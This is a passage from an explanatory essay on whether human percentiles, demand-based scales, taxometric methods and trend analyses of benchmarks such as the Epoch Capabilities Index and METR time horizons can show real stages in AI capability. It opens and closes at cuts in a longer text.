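On other tests, difficulty for humans and difficulty for models agree less. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found weak positive correlations between the two on ARC, a set of science questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, most measures of human difficulty had no correlation or a negative correlation with difficulty for models. Crude measures may explain some of this, since an expert's rating or a question's school year only approximates the share of people who get it wrong. But studies that compare models with actual examinees also find mismatches. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a study in which ten models stood in for examinees on 1,031 items from a national test in Brazil and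 consistently made the items look easier than they were.

A model's percentile can depend heavily on the choice of questions. Suppose that people average 60% on each of two mathematics tests that look interchangeable to an examiner. If the first test contains more of the questions that models tend to answer correctly, a model might score 80% on it, well above the average person, but only 55% on the second, which is below average.

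A test can measure different things when AI systems take it in different languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looked for differential item functioning, in which a question is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. It found this between English and other languages in about 48% of the questions in a multilingual arithmetic benchmark and 32% of the questions in MMLU. For Swahili, the MMLU figure was 69%, so a level that a system earns in English may not apply in Swahili.

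### Contamination

A model may also do well because its training data contained the test questions or close copies of them, which AI researchers call contamination. Suppose a model can solve half the questions on a test and has memorised the answers to 30% of the test. It gets all the memorised questions right and half of the others, so its score is 30% + 35% = 65%. If people average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, memorisation has raised the model from the 50th percentile to the 93rd. An invariance check is unlikely to detect this if the memorised questions are spread evenly over the test.

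Keeping questions private prevents the most direct leaks, but a developer can still train a model on thousands of similar questions, which may raise its score much more than it improves the ability the test is meant to measure.

Contamination and other quirks of a test distort comparisons between models less than comparisons between models and people. Sühr and colleagues describe a study in which researchers recreated the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks. The accuracy of individual models changed a lot, but their ranking stayed the same. However, rankings are reliably stable only among models trained on the same data, and no person has the same training as a model. A benchmark can therefore rank two models correctly and still place both at the wrong human percentile.

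### From a narrow test to a broad ability

Even an accurate percentile covers only what is on the test. With people, we can often infer more because their abilities correlate. If an exam correlates at 0.6 with some untested skill, our best guess is that a person who scores two standard deviations above average on the exam is 1.2 standard deviations above average at the skill, or at about the 88th percentile.

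The same calculation isn't valid for a machine. Benchmark scores correlate across models, but those correlations only help predict how one model compares with other models. Every model could be at the human 99th percentile in one ability and the 10th in another, even if the two abilities correlated perfectly across models.

Exams for people also leave out things nearly every candidate can do. Bar exams don't test whether a candidate will invent court cases, since few people qualified to take the exam would do that. Sühr and colleagues argue that publicity about AI passing the bar exam encourages misplaced trust, and mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing fake, AI-generated cases.

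Mineault and colleagues asked leading models from late 2025 to build an app for practising simple chess endgames. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but often filled it with impossible positions. A novice programmer might have struggled with the dragging but would have checked that the app could be used for practice. Newer models may well have overcome this failure. The difficulty for a tiered framework is that success at the hard part of a task is weaker evidence of success at the easy part for a machine than for a person.

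### DeepMind's cognitive framework

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell and colleagues, tries to deal with several of these problems. They think that earlier efforts, including the CHC-based score in *A Definition of AGI*, cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their framework divides cognition into ten faculties, of which the last two combine several of the others:

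| Faculty | What a system must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Perception | Take in and process information such as images, sound and text |
| Generation | Produce text, speech and actions, including control of a computer |
| Attention | Focus on what matters and ignore distractions |
| Learning | Acquire new knowledge and skills |
| Memory | Store and retrieve information over time |
| Reasoning | Draw valid conclusions and inferences |
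| Metacognition | Know, monitor and control its own thinking |
| Executive functions | Plan, hold back unsuitable responses and switch approach |
| Problem solving | Find effective solutions in particular fields |
| Social cognition | Interpret social information and respond appropriately |

The faculties come from research on people, but they describe what a system achieves rather than how it works. Burnell and colleagues accept that some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines may have abilities that aren't on the list.

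The evaluation has three stages. First, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate a particular ability as far as possible, and the tasks should vary in format and in how hard people find them. The tasks should stay private to prevent contamination, and an independent third party should audit the tasks and the results.

Second, testers give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the US.

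Third, they work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile. A system below the human median on any faculty is likely to struggle with at least some real work. One above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample across the whole range. Even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample includes the full extent of human ability. In a sample of 200 people, for instance, only two are in the top 1%.

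Burnell and colleagues also want testers to report how uncertain each result is. A faculty score can be wrong because the tasks are poor, because they measure something other than the intended faculty, or because a system gives different answers when it repeats a task.

The framework tests whole systems, including their built-in tools, rather than bare models. This is sensible because people use whole systems, and outsiders often can't separate a model from the software around it. But it complicates comparison with people, because if a system can search the internet, a history quiz measures its ability to search rather than its memory. Burnell and colleagues say people in the baseline should at least have the same tools, although the quiz still wouldn't measure memory.

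These steps would make human comparisons much fairer, but equal conditions don't guarantee measurement invariance. Even with identical instructions, the questions that are hard for a person can differ from those that are hard for a system. The protocol doesn't include a check for invariance, and one would be worth adding. DeepMind also still had tests to build when it published the framework in March 2026, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

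### Changing the reference group

The 2026 framework compares systems with adults who have finished secondary school, whereas Levels of AGI compares them with adults who have the relevant skill. The choice of comparison group matters a great deal for some tasks.

Suppose 1,000 adults with a secondary education take a programming test, and 50 of them can program. An AI system does better than all 950 who can't program and 20 of the 50 who can. Compared with the programmers, it is at the 40th percentile, which is too low for Competent, so Levels of AGI would rate it as Emerging. Compared with the whole sample, it has beaten 970 of 1,000 people and is at the 97th percentile. If the same percentile boundaries were applied to the whole sample, the system would be rated Expert, two levels higher, although nobody's score had changed, including its own.

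Burnell and colleagues don't assign levels this way, and they measure broad faculties rather than jobs. The gap should be smaller for a faculty everyone uses, such as reasoning, but it may not disappear. If people who reason for a living average one standard deviation above the general sample and vary by the same amount, their median is at the 84th percentile of that sample.

The right reference group depends on the question. The general sample is suitable for comparing a system with ordinary people, and the skilled group for judging whether it could replace a professional. Readers can't use a percentile for either purpose unless they know which group it refers to.

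### Scales based on what a task demands

A scale can also describe tasks by what they require instead of who can do them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Nature*) introduces such a method, called ADeLe, which rates every question on 18 scales. Eleven concern cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds. Five concern areas of knowledge, and two concern how unusual the question is and how long it takes. The unusualness scale helps identify contamination, since a model is more likely to have seen common questions in training.

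Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o written descriptions of each level and had it rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

They then tested 15 models and plotted each one's success rate against the level of demand on each scale. To reduce interference from other demands, they included a question in a scale's plot only if none of its other demands was higher than its demand on that scale. A model's ability is the level at which the fitted curve gives it a 50% chance of success. For example, Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science. Its average accuracy on the questions in that plot was 62%, and would fall below 40% if the test contained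 hundreds of copies of the hardest questions. Its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be the same.

The method also predicts well which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor on the demand ratings and scored it by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. The predictor averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model they trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.69 on new benchmarks.

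These results are impressive, but they don't show that each scale measures what its name suggests. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the ratings predicted success about as well as the full set. Their predictions for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model they tested, were also worse on new benchmarks (0.71) than on familiar tasks (0.85). They had very few questions at level 5 or above, so the scales were least informative about the best models. Systems have become much stronger since then. The first version of the scales covers only text.

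Relying on a language model to rate the questions also risks misjudging how hard they are. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that GPT-5's estimates of difficulty correlated at only 0.34 with difficulty for students, and that models agreed more with one another than with the human results. GPT-4o's demand ratings did agree closely with those of five of the ADeLe researchers. This shows that the model and the researchers interpreted the descriptions in the same way, but not that the levels match what people or machines find hard.

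The scales aren't fully independent of people either. Zhou and colleagues set the levels by the rule of thumb that about one person in 100 should be able to solve a level 3 question and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. They designed level 6 to be twice as demanding as level 3, but nobody has established by experiment that it is.

The main advantage of fixed scales is that a model's position doesn't change when other models improve. In a technical blog post, the ADeLe Team points out that the results of factor analysis change as new models enter the sample, because an ability that every model has or every model lacks doesn't show up as a factor. The team also found that the initial choice of abilities mattered less than checking whether they predict performance. The OECD's indicators lack that check because experts assign the levels.

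### When to keep the human comparison

Human comparisons are still useful because most people have some idea of what a typical adult or a good lawyer can do, while hardly anyone knows what level 4 logical reasoning is. Many decisions about AI also depend on whether it can substitute for people. An employer wants to know whether a system can do a job as well as the people who do it now, and a safety team may want to know whether a model can give a novice help that once required an expert.

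Such comparisons don't always require measurement invariance. Suppose a firm gives an AI system and its own translators the same fifty contracts, and lawyers judge the translations without knowing who produced them. If the system does better than 90% of the translators, the firm has learned what it needed to know about translating contracts like these, whether or not the system has "language ability" in the human sense. Invariance becomes necessary when someone treats the result as a measure of that wider ability or uses it to predict performance on other kinds of work. A level worded as "better than 90% of working translators at translating commercial contracts" avoids both of these uses.

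Human percentiles can't distinguish between AI systems that outperform everyone in the sample, even if one system can solve much harder problems than another. Demand-based scales could in principle extend beyond this level, but someone would have to write and check questions that no one in the sample can answer.

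## Telling real stages from cuts on a continuous scale

A percentile or a demand rating places a system on a scale, but it can't show whether a tier boundary separates two distinct kinds of system or is just a cutoff someone chose on a continuous range. Psychologists have the same problem with people. An IQ above 125 might mark a distinct kind of mind, or it might just be the top 5% of a continuous range. Psychologists have developed statistical methods to find out which.

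### Latent traits and latent classes

A latent trait model assumes that people differ only in degree. For tests made up of separate questions, psychologists usually use an item response model, which gives the probability that a person answers a question correctly:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates people just below that difficulty from people just above it. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. For someone one unit above it, the chance is 73% if a is 1 and 95% if a is 3. In the Rasch model, the simplest version, every question has the same discrimination.

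A latent class model assumes that people belong to a few separate groups, and that everyone in a group has the same chance of getting a given question right. Suppose 30% of people are experts, who get each question right 90% of the time, and the rest are novices, who get each right 20% of the time. The chance that a random person gets two questions right is 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.2², or about 27%. If the answers were independent, it would be about 17%. The answers are therefore correlated across the whole population, although within either group, knowing one answer doesn't help predict the other.

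Comparing how well a continuous model and a model with classes fit the data often can't show whether the stages are real. Stamovlasis and Vaiopoulou (2025), in *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs*, point out that many continuous models have statistically equivalent versions with classes. A model with enough classes can closely approximate a continuous scale. Latent class analysis also assumes that classes exist, so a good fit doesn't show that they do.

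### The mean above minus below a cut

Researchers use taxometric methods to look for traces that a real boundary would leave in the data. The American psychologist Paul Meehl began publishing these methods in technical reports in the 1960s. He suspected that some people belong to a distinct category with a vulnerability to schizophrenia, and he wanted a way to check. Psychologists call a real category of this kind a taxon.

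The procedure called "mean above minus below a cut" (MAMBAC) needs only two measures, such as a reasoning test and a memory test. The analyst lines everyone up by reasoning score and makes a cut near the bottom. They then take the average memory score of the people above the cut and subtract the average of those below it. They repeat this calculation, moving the cut up a little each time until it reaches the top, and plot the differences.

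Two invented cases show why the shape of the curve matters. In the first, 30% of people belong to a high-ability kind that averages 60 on the memory test, while everyone else averages 40. The reasoning test ranks all the high-ability people above all the others, but within each kind the two tests are unrelated. In the second, there is only one dimension, scores on both tests follow a normal curve and correlate at 0.6, and memory scores have a standard deviation of 10.

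| Share of people above the cut | Difference with two kinds | Difference with one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| 70% | 8.6 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| 30% | 20.0 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 15.6 | 11.7 |

If there are two kinds of people, the difference between the average scores on either side of the cut is largest where the cut separates the two kinds exactly. At any other cut, one side contains a mixture, which brings the averages closer together. If people vary along a single dimension instead, the curve is shaped like a bowl, because a cut near either end isolates people with extreme scores.

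Real curves are messier because tests separate groups imperfectly, a rare group pushes the peak to the edge of the plot, and badly skewed scores can make a continuous trait look like a category. For decades researchers judged the curves by eye, which made it easy to see what they expected.

Since 2007 they have had a numerical index. The analyst simulates two data sets that resemble the real one in sample size, score distributions and correlations, but builds one from categories and the other from a dimension. The same procedure then produces a curve for each, and the index compares how far the real curve lies from both:

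index = distance from dimensional curve / (distance from dimensional curve + distance from categorical curve)

If the real curve is 0.03 from the dimensional one and 0.01 from the categorical one, the index is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01), or 0.75, which favours categories. Researchers commonly treat values between 0.45 and 0.55 as ambiguous.

They also average the index over several procedures. One of these, MAXCOV, divides people into narrow bands by their score on one test and measures how strongly two other tests vary together within each band. This covariance stays roughly flat across the bands if people differ along a single dimension, but if there are two kinds of people, it is highest in the band with equal numbers of each, because the other bands contain mostly one kind. Another procedure, L-Mode, estimates a single factor score for each person and checks whether the distribution of scores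 has one peak or two.

### Kinds of people are rare

*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) combined 317 findings from 183 articles that used the index. The findings covered mental disorders, personality, sexuality and other differences between people. About five times as many findings supported a dimension as supported categories, and the average index was 0.40. The findings did not clearly favour categories in any of the 17 subject areas. The most plausible candidates for real categories were six conditions, including autism, problem gambling and alcohol use disorder.

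Haslam and colleagues also looked at 185 findings from studies that had not used the index. Of these, 58% had reported a category, compared with 17% of the findings that used it. The gap remained after they allowed for differences in subject, so many of the early categories probably did not exist. Tests on simulated data with a known structure found no significant bias towards dimensions in the index, which could otherwise have caused the gap.

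Poor sampling can also make the index misleading. *Categories or dimensions* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 taxometric studies of neurodevelopmental conditions. All five studies of whether ADHD is a category found a dimension instead, as did both studies of language impairment. All four studies of whether autism is a category found that it was, but all four had at least partly combined people from different sources, such as patients and members of the public.

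The reviewers simulated a perfectly continuous trait and gave a diagnosis to everyone in the top 1%. They drew 1,000 people from the general population and added 1,000 with the diagnosis. Over 1,000 repetitions, the index had a median of 0.88 and never fell below 0.80, which would normally count as strong evidence for a category. When they drew all 2,000 people from the general population, the median was 0.47. Adding so many diagnosed people had created a second cluster at the top of the scale.

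A collection of AI models could mislead in the same way if it contained the leading systems and many small, cheap ones but few in between.

### What has been tested for cognitive ability

Psychologists have done little of this work on cognitive ability itself. The 17 areas in the 2020 analysis did not include it, and the 2026 review found no taxometric studies of intellectual disability. The only study it found of a learning disorder was about subtypes of dyslexia.

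The most direct evidence comes from *Intellectual giftedness in adult lifespan* (Toffalini, Borella and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether people with an IQ of at least 125 form a separate kind. It used Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale scores from 2,173 Italians aged 16 to 90, of whom 111 met that threshold. The sample was representative of the population, which avoids the mixing problem. The average index was 0.438 using the ten core subtests and 0.452 using all fifteen. The team concluded that giftedness is the upper end of a continuum, but both values are close to the edge of the ambiguous band, so they support that conclusion only mildly.

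They also simulated a population with the same averages and correlations as the real one but no separate kinds of people, and compared its gifted members with the real gifted members. Their ability profiles matched closely among younger adults. From about age 50, the real gifted group scored up to 6 IQ points higher on visual tasks than the simulated group. This is a small departure from a pure continuum, and at most ages it appeared in only one of the five abilities.

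The IQ scores of the gifted group also followed the tail of a normal curve, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because test publishers scale IQ scores to fit that curve, which could hide a second peak in the raw scores.

A study of adults can't rule out stages in childhood either, because if every child changes suddenly by the age of ten, all the adults have already changed. The closest taxometric evidence on children is about their understanding of science, and comes from *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* (Stamovlasis, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2018). They tested two groups of Greek pupils on what matter is made of and a third, aged 6 to 12, on the shape of the Earth. According to many theories in this field, children have distinct mental models, such as a flat Earth or a round one, and latent class analysis found two or three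 classes in each group. The taxometric index was 0.54, 0.41 and 0.37. Stamovlasis and colleagues call the first two results ambiguous and the last slightly in favour of a continuous dimension.

One possible explanation they give is that the change is sudden in some children and gradual in others. Pooling the two groups could then hide the sudden changes, so a smooth range across children is only weak evidence that each child improves smoothly.

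### The Ising model

The main theoretical reason to expect real stages is that a network whose parts influence one another can change state suddenly. The standard example is the Ising model, which physicists developed to explain magnetism. Each part is in one of two states, +1 or −1. The parts are particles in a magnet, but they could also be a child's ideas about some topic, each either right (+1) or wrong (−1).

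Parts with a positive link tend to agree. In the version that Finnemann, Borsboom and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Theoretical and Statistical Ising Model*, the probability of a whole pattern of states is proportional to

exp(h Σ xᵢ + Σ ωᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ)

when the model's overall weight on agreement is set to 1. Here xᵢ is the state of part i, h is an outside push such as teaching, and ωᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between parts i and j. The second sum runs over all linked pairs. With only two parts, a link of strength 1 and no outside push, a pattern in which they agree has a weight of e¹ (2.72) and one in which they disagree has a weight of e⁻¹ (0.37). They therefore agree 88% of the time.

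Nothing in this model resembles a general ability, yet *Network Psychometrics* (2016) explains that it is equivalent to certain item response models. The simplest case is a network of N questions in which every pair has a link of strength K/N. The probability of a pattern then depends only on S, the sum of all the states, and is proportional to exp(hS + KS²/2N). A standard identity replaces the squared term with an integral over a new variable, θ:

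exp(KS²/2N) ∝ ∫ exp(−Nθ²/2K) × exp(θS) dθ

For any fixed value of θ, the remaining expression splits into a separate factor for each question. The answers are then independent of one another, and the probability of getting each one right is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−2(θ + h)))

This is the Rasch model, with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of −h. So, as with mutualism and a common factor, the same answers could come from ideas that support one another or from a single ability that affects every question. *Inverse generalised spin models of answers to questionnaires* (2026) concludes that fitting a network model to people's answers doesn't reveal what produced them.

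### When a network jumps

How the network behaves depends on the strength of its links. In a large network with equal links, we can replace the influence of all the other parts with their average state, m. Each part then feels a total push of Km + h, where Km comes from the other parts and h from outside. A part that feels a push of u has an average state of (eᵘ − e⁻ᵘ)/(eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ), which mathematicians write as tanh u. Since every part is alike, that average must itself equal m:

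m = tanh(Km + h)

The share of correct answers is (1 + m)/2, so every answer is wrong when m is −1, half are right when m is 0, and all are right when m is 1.

The table gives the solutions for weak links (K = 0.5) and strong links (K = 1.5). With strong links, the result depends on whether the push has risen from a low value or fallen from a high one.

| Outside push (h) | Weak links | Strong links, push rising | Strong links, push falling |
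|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 28% correct | 4% correct | 4% correct |
| −0.20 | 32% | 4% | 82% |
| 0 | 50% | 7% | 93% |
| 0.20 | 68% | 18% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 72% | 96% | 96% |

A little more teaching always produces a little more success when the links are weak. When they are strong, teaching seems to have almost no effect for a long time, because the many wrong ideas pull the few right ones back. Then the low state suddenly disappears and the network moves to the high one.

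A state stops being stable when a small change in m produces an equally large change in tanh(Km + h), which requires K(1 − m²) = 1. For K = 1.5, the low state therefore ends at m = −0.58. Substituting this value into the equation gives h = 0.21, where the share of correct answers jumps from 21% to 96%. The change reverses only when the push falls below −0.21, where the high state disappears. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis.

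The network also has no stable state between 21% and 79% correct. Simulated networks of depression symptoms behaved similarly in *Major depression as a complex dynamic system* (2016). When the links between symptoms were strong enough, the networks passed through a "forbidden zone" of about two to nine symptoms without settling there. In the most strongly linked network, stress had to fall further to end a depressed state than it had risen to start one.

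The two jump points get closer as the links weaken. They are at ±0.53 when K is 2, ±0.21 when K is 1.5 and ±0.06 when K is 1.2, and they meet at zero when K is 1. If K is below 1, no push produces a jump, however strong it is. On a graph of K against h, the jump points trace two curves that meet at a sharp point, or cusp, which is why mathematicians call this pattern a cusp catastrophe. *Cusp singularity in mean field Ising model* (2017) finds the cusp in the same place.

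In the Rasch model equivalent to the network, with no outside push, the distribution of θ has one peak when K is below 1 and, if the network is large, two peaks when K is above 1. A small, continuous increase in how strongly ideas support one another can therefore turn a continuum of people into two groups.

These results describe an idealised network. Real ideas don't all have equal links, and the transition is less sharp in small networks, where chance alone can change the state early. More importantly, Finnemann and colleagues knew of no psychological or social phenomenon for which anyone had measured the critical point at which disorder gives way to order.

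### Piaget's tasks and arithmetic

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children's reasoning develops in stages. In one of his tasks, a child sees liquid poured from a wide glass into a narrow one, where it rises higher. Younger children typically say that there is now more liquid, because they consistently apply a mistaken theory that a higher level means more liquid. On ten questions with two options each, a guesser would get about five right, but a child with this theory could get none.

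van der Maas and colleagues think that a network of related ideas lies behind such answers, and that it can flip from a mostly wrong state to a mostly right one. They expect sudden change here, at least under good testing conditions. When a psychologist tests each child individually, they predict jumps and clear differences in kind. Under worse conditions, they expect the same ability to look more gradual. A noisy test that shows smooth progress is therefore weak evidence against a stage.

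They don't expect jumps in arithmetic. A child who knows no multiplication usually has no consistent wrong theory of it, so performance rises from nothing or from guessing. For abilities like this, they didn't think they had a suitable network equivalent of the item response model. They also regard most cognitive abilities as more like arithmetic than like Piaget's tasks. The paper doesn't test these theoretical predictions on new data, but they suggest that a sudden change is more plausible where a learner has to replace one coherent way of thinking with another than where the learner adds facts and skills one by one.

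### Signs of a real stage

A network model permits real stages without guaranteeing them, since the same equation gives smooth growth or a jump depending on K. Someone who claims that a tier is a real stage should therefore be able to point to some of these signs:

- **Two-peaked scores.** Many people or systems score low, many score high, and there is a dip between them. The sample must not leave out the middle, and the questions should vary in difficulty. Ten near-copies of one question will produce mostly very low and very high scores even if the underlying ability is continuous.
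- **Few intermediate cases.** When testers measure the same learners often, they rarely find anyone halfway, and those they do find soon move on. Frequent testing is essential because a child tested once a year can seem to have jumped after twelve months of steady progress.
- **Different points for gain and loss.** The ability appears when support rises past one level and disappears only when support falls below a lower one. This is the most specific sign, because a line drawn across a smooth scale doesn't produce it. Testers still have to rule out simpler explanations, such as a child remembering the answers.

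The last sign is hard to test for in an AI model. If a tester gives more hints and then fewer, but starts a new conversation each time, the earlier hints can't affect the answers of a model without memory between conversations. The tester would have to vary the hints within one conversation, or vary the training itself.

Finding a stage also doesn't justify every boundary near it. In the network with strong links, cuts at 30% and 70% correct would sort almost everyone the same way, because hardly anyone scores in between. But a cut at 95% would divide people who are in the same high state.

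## Looking for jumps in the record of AI performance

Some researchers have looked for sudden gains in AI by comparing models of different sizes to see whether an ability appears abruptly as models grow. Others have tracked the best models over time. The two methods can give different results, because a company may combine many small internal improvements into one large public release.

### Abilities that appeared with scale

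In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. A standard example was adding three-digit numbers. Small versions of GPT-3 got almost every sum wrong, and accuracy improved little with size until it suddenly climbed in the largest versions. This worried safety researchers, because the lack of a dangerous skill in one model seemed to be little evidence that the next would lack it too.

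BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, offers one way to measure such a jump. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, the project used two indicators, linearity and "breakthroughness". Breakthroughness is the total rise in score divided by the median step from one model size to the next. Suppose six models of increasing size score 20, 21, 20, 22, 21 and 60%. The total rise is 40 points and the median step is 1, so breakthroughness is 40. If the scores had risen by 8 points each time, it would be 5.

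The result depends on which model sizes developers happened to train. If a developer trains four more models with sizes between those of the last two, and they score 29, 37, 45 and 52%, the median step becomes 7 percentage points and breakthroughness falls to about 6.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will get a five-digit answer right 3% of the time, rising to 33% at 80% per digit and 77% at 95%. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The researchers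 also scored image-recognition networks more harshly, which made the networks seem to gain abilities suddenly.

This explains many of the reported jumps, but it doesn't make them unimportant. People usually want the whole sum to be right.

### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, all of which must go right, and each step succeeds or fails independently. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 99% per step, the probability is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

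| Reliability per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps | Success over 200 steps | Steps for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost 0 | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.004% | 14 |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% | 34 |
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 13% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 693 |

The ability improves smoothly here, but what people can use the system for changes abruptly. Hardly anyone would give work to a system that fails 199 times out of 200, but one that succeeds 60% of the time is useful if someone can check the results. Unlike the Ising model with strong links, this system can also have any success rate in between, such as about a third at 98% per step.

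The last column comes from solving pⁿ = 0.5 for n, where p is the reliability per step and n is the number of steps. This gives n = ln 0.5/ln p, which is close to 0.69/(1 − p) when errors are rare. A system that makes errors a tenth as often can therefore manage tasks about ten times as long. If developers halve the error rate at regular intervals, the manageable task length doubles each time, so it can grow exponentially without a jump in any ability.

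When the system becomes useful or dangerous also depends on whether someone can try again. An attacker with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. A tester who makes only 100 attempts has a 61% chance of seeing no successes, and may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability.

Real systems don't fit this model exactly, because they can notice and repair their mistakes, and because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on software tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task, it would get the same result all six times on only about 3% of them. GPT-5 therefore failed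 mostly because some tasks were beyond its ability, rather than because of random slips.

### Sudden changes during training

Comparisons of finished models can miss a sudden change partway through training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, reported that small language models abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict what came next. At the same stage of training, the models formed "induction heads", internal components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. The researchers measured prediction error, which is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the change.

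Results can also vary between training runs. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained many copies of small models on artificial tasks, such as applying a rule to longer sequences than those in training. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. On some tasks the results fell into two clusters, because a run either learned the rule or didn't. The proportion of runs that learned it rose gradually with model size.

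Suppose 10% of training runs succeed at one model size, 30% at the next and 60% at the one after. A developer who trains one model of each size may see two failures and then a success, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. But another set of runs could show the jump at a different size.

The individual runs in this study show a real jump, although the average over runs is smooth. Two clusters with little between them are one sign of a real stage. But the evidence comes mainly from small models and artificial tasks. Developers rarely train their largest models twice, so it is hard to know how much luck affects them.

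### Jumps, bends and release gaps

On a chart of scores against release dates, three different events can look alike. Suppose an index normally rises by one point a month.

| Event | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in level | A model scores 7 points above the trend, and later models stay 7 points above it | Fit a trend that includes a step, and check that later models, preferably from several developers, stay above the old line |
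| Change in slope | The index starts to rise by two points a month, so models are 12 points above the old trend after a year and 24 after two | Compare one straight line with two joined lines, allowing for the freedom to choose where they join |
| Release gap | Nobody releases a model for seven months, and the next one scores 7 points more than the last | Check the new model against the trend line, and add unreleased versions or plot models by training date |

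A single model above the trend line can't establish a jump in level or a change in slope, because it may be an unusually good model or a lucky measurement. A slope means little unless equal distances on the scale represent equal amounts of progress.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks are poor measures of the rate of progress because scores flatten near the maximum. Krakauer found that the best scores on MMLU and GPQA Diamond follow S-shaped curves that level off at 94% and 92%, so slower progress on either may only mean that the test has too few hard questions left.

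The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. It uses a version of the item response model that treats whole benchmarks as the questions. The analyst estimates every AI model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and discrimination together from a table of published scores.

This allows comparisons between models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose two benchmarks both have a discrimination of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy one. A newer model scores 90% on the easy one and 10% on the hard one, and the newest scores 50% on the hard one. Under the item response formula, a score of 90% puts a model 2.2 units above a benchmark's difficulty, and 10% puts it 2.2 units below. The newest model is therefore 4.4 units above the oldest. The comparison depends entirely on the middle model, so an error in its scores would affect the whole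 scale.

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best models' rate of improvement on the index had nearly doubled around April 2024. Progress may have accelerated again since, at least at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times.

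That whole range is above 1, which is evidence that the slope really changed. But the measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the bend would still appear with different benchmarks.

A change in slope may also understate how much has changed inside a company. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, treats capability as the product of computing power and better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so Cotra estimates that their labour would have to become roughly four to nine times as productive, and perhaps ten times once the easier ideas run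 out. These figures depend on a very simple model of research. If they are roughly right, the slope of the index would only double even after a very large change in how research happens.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure uses a more familiar unit, time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

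METR gives a model a large set of software tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log H − log t)))

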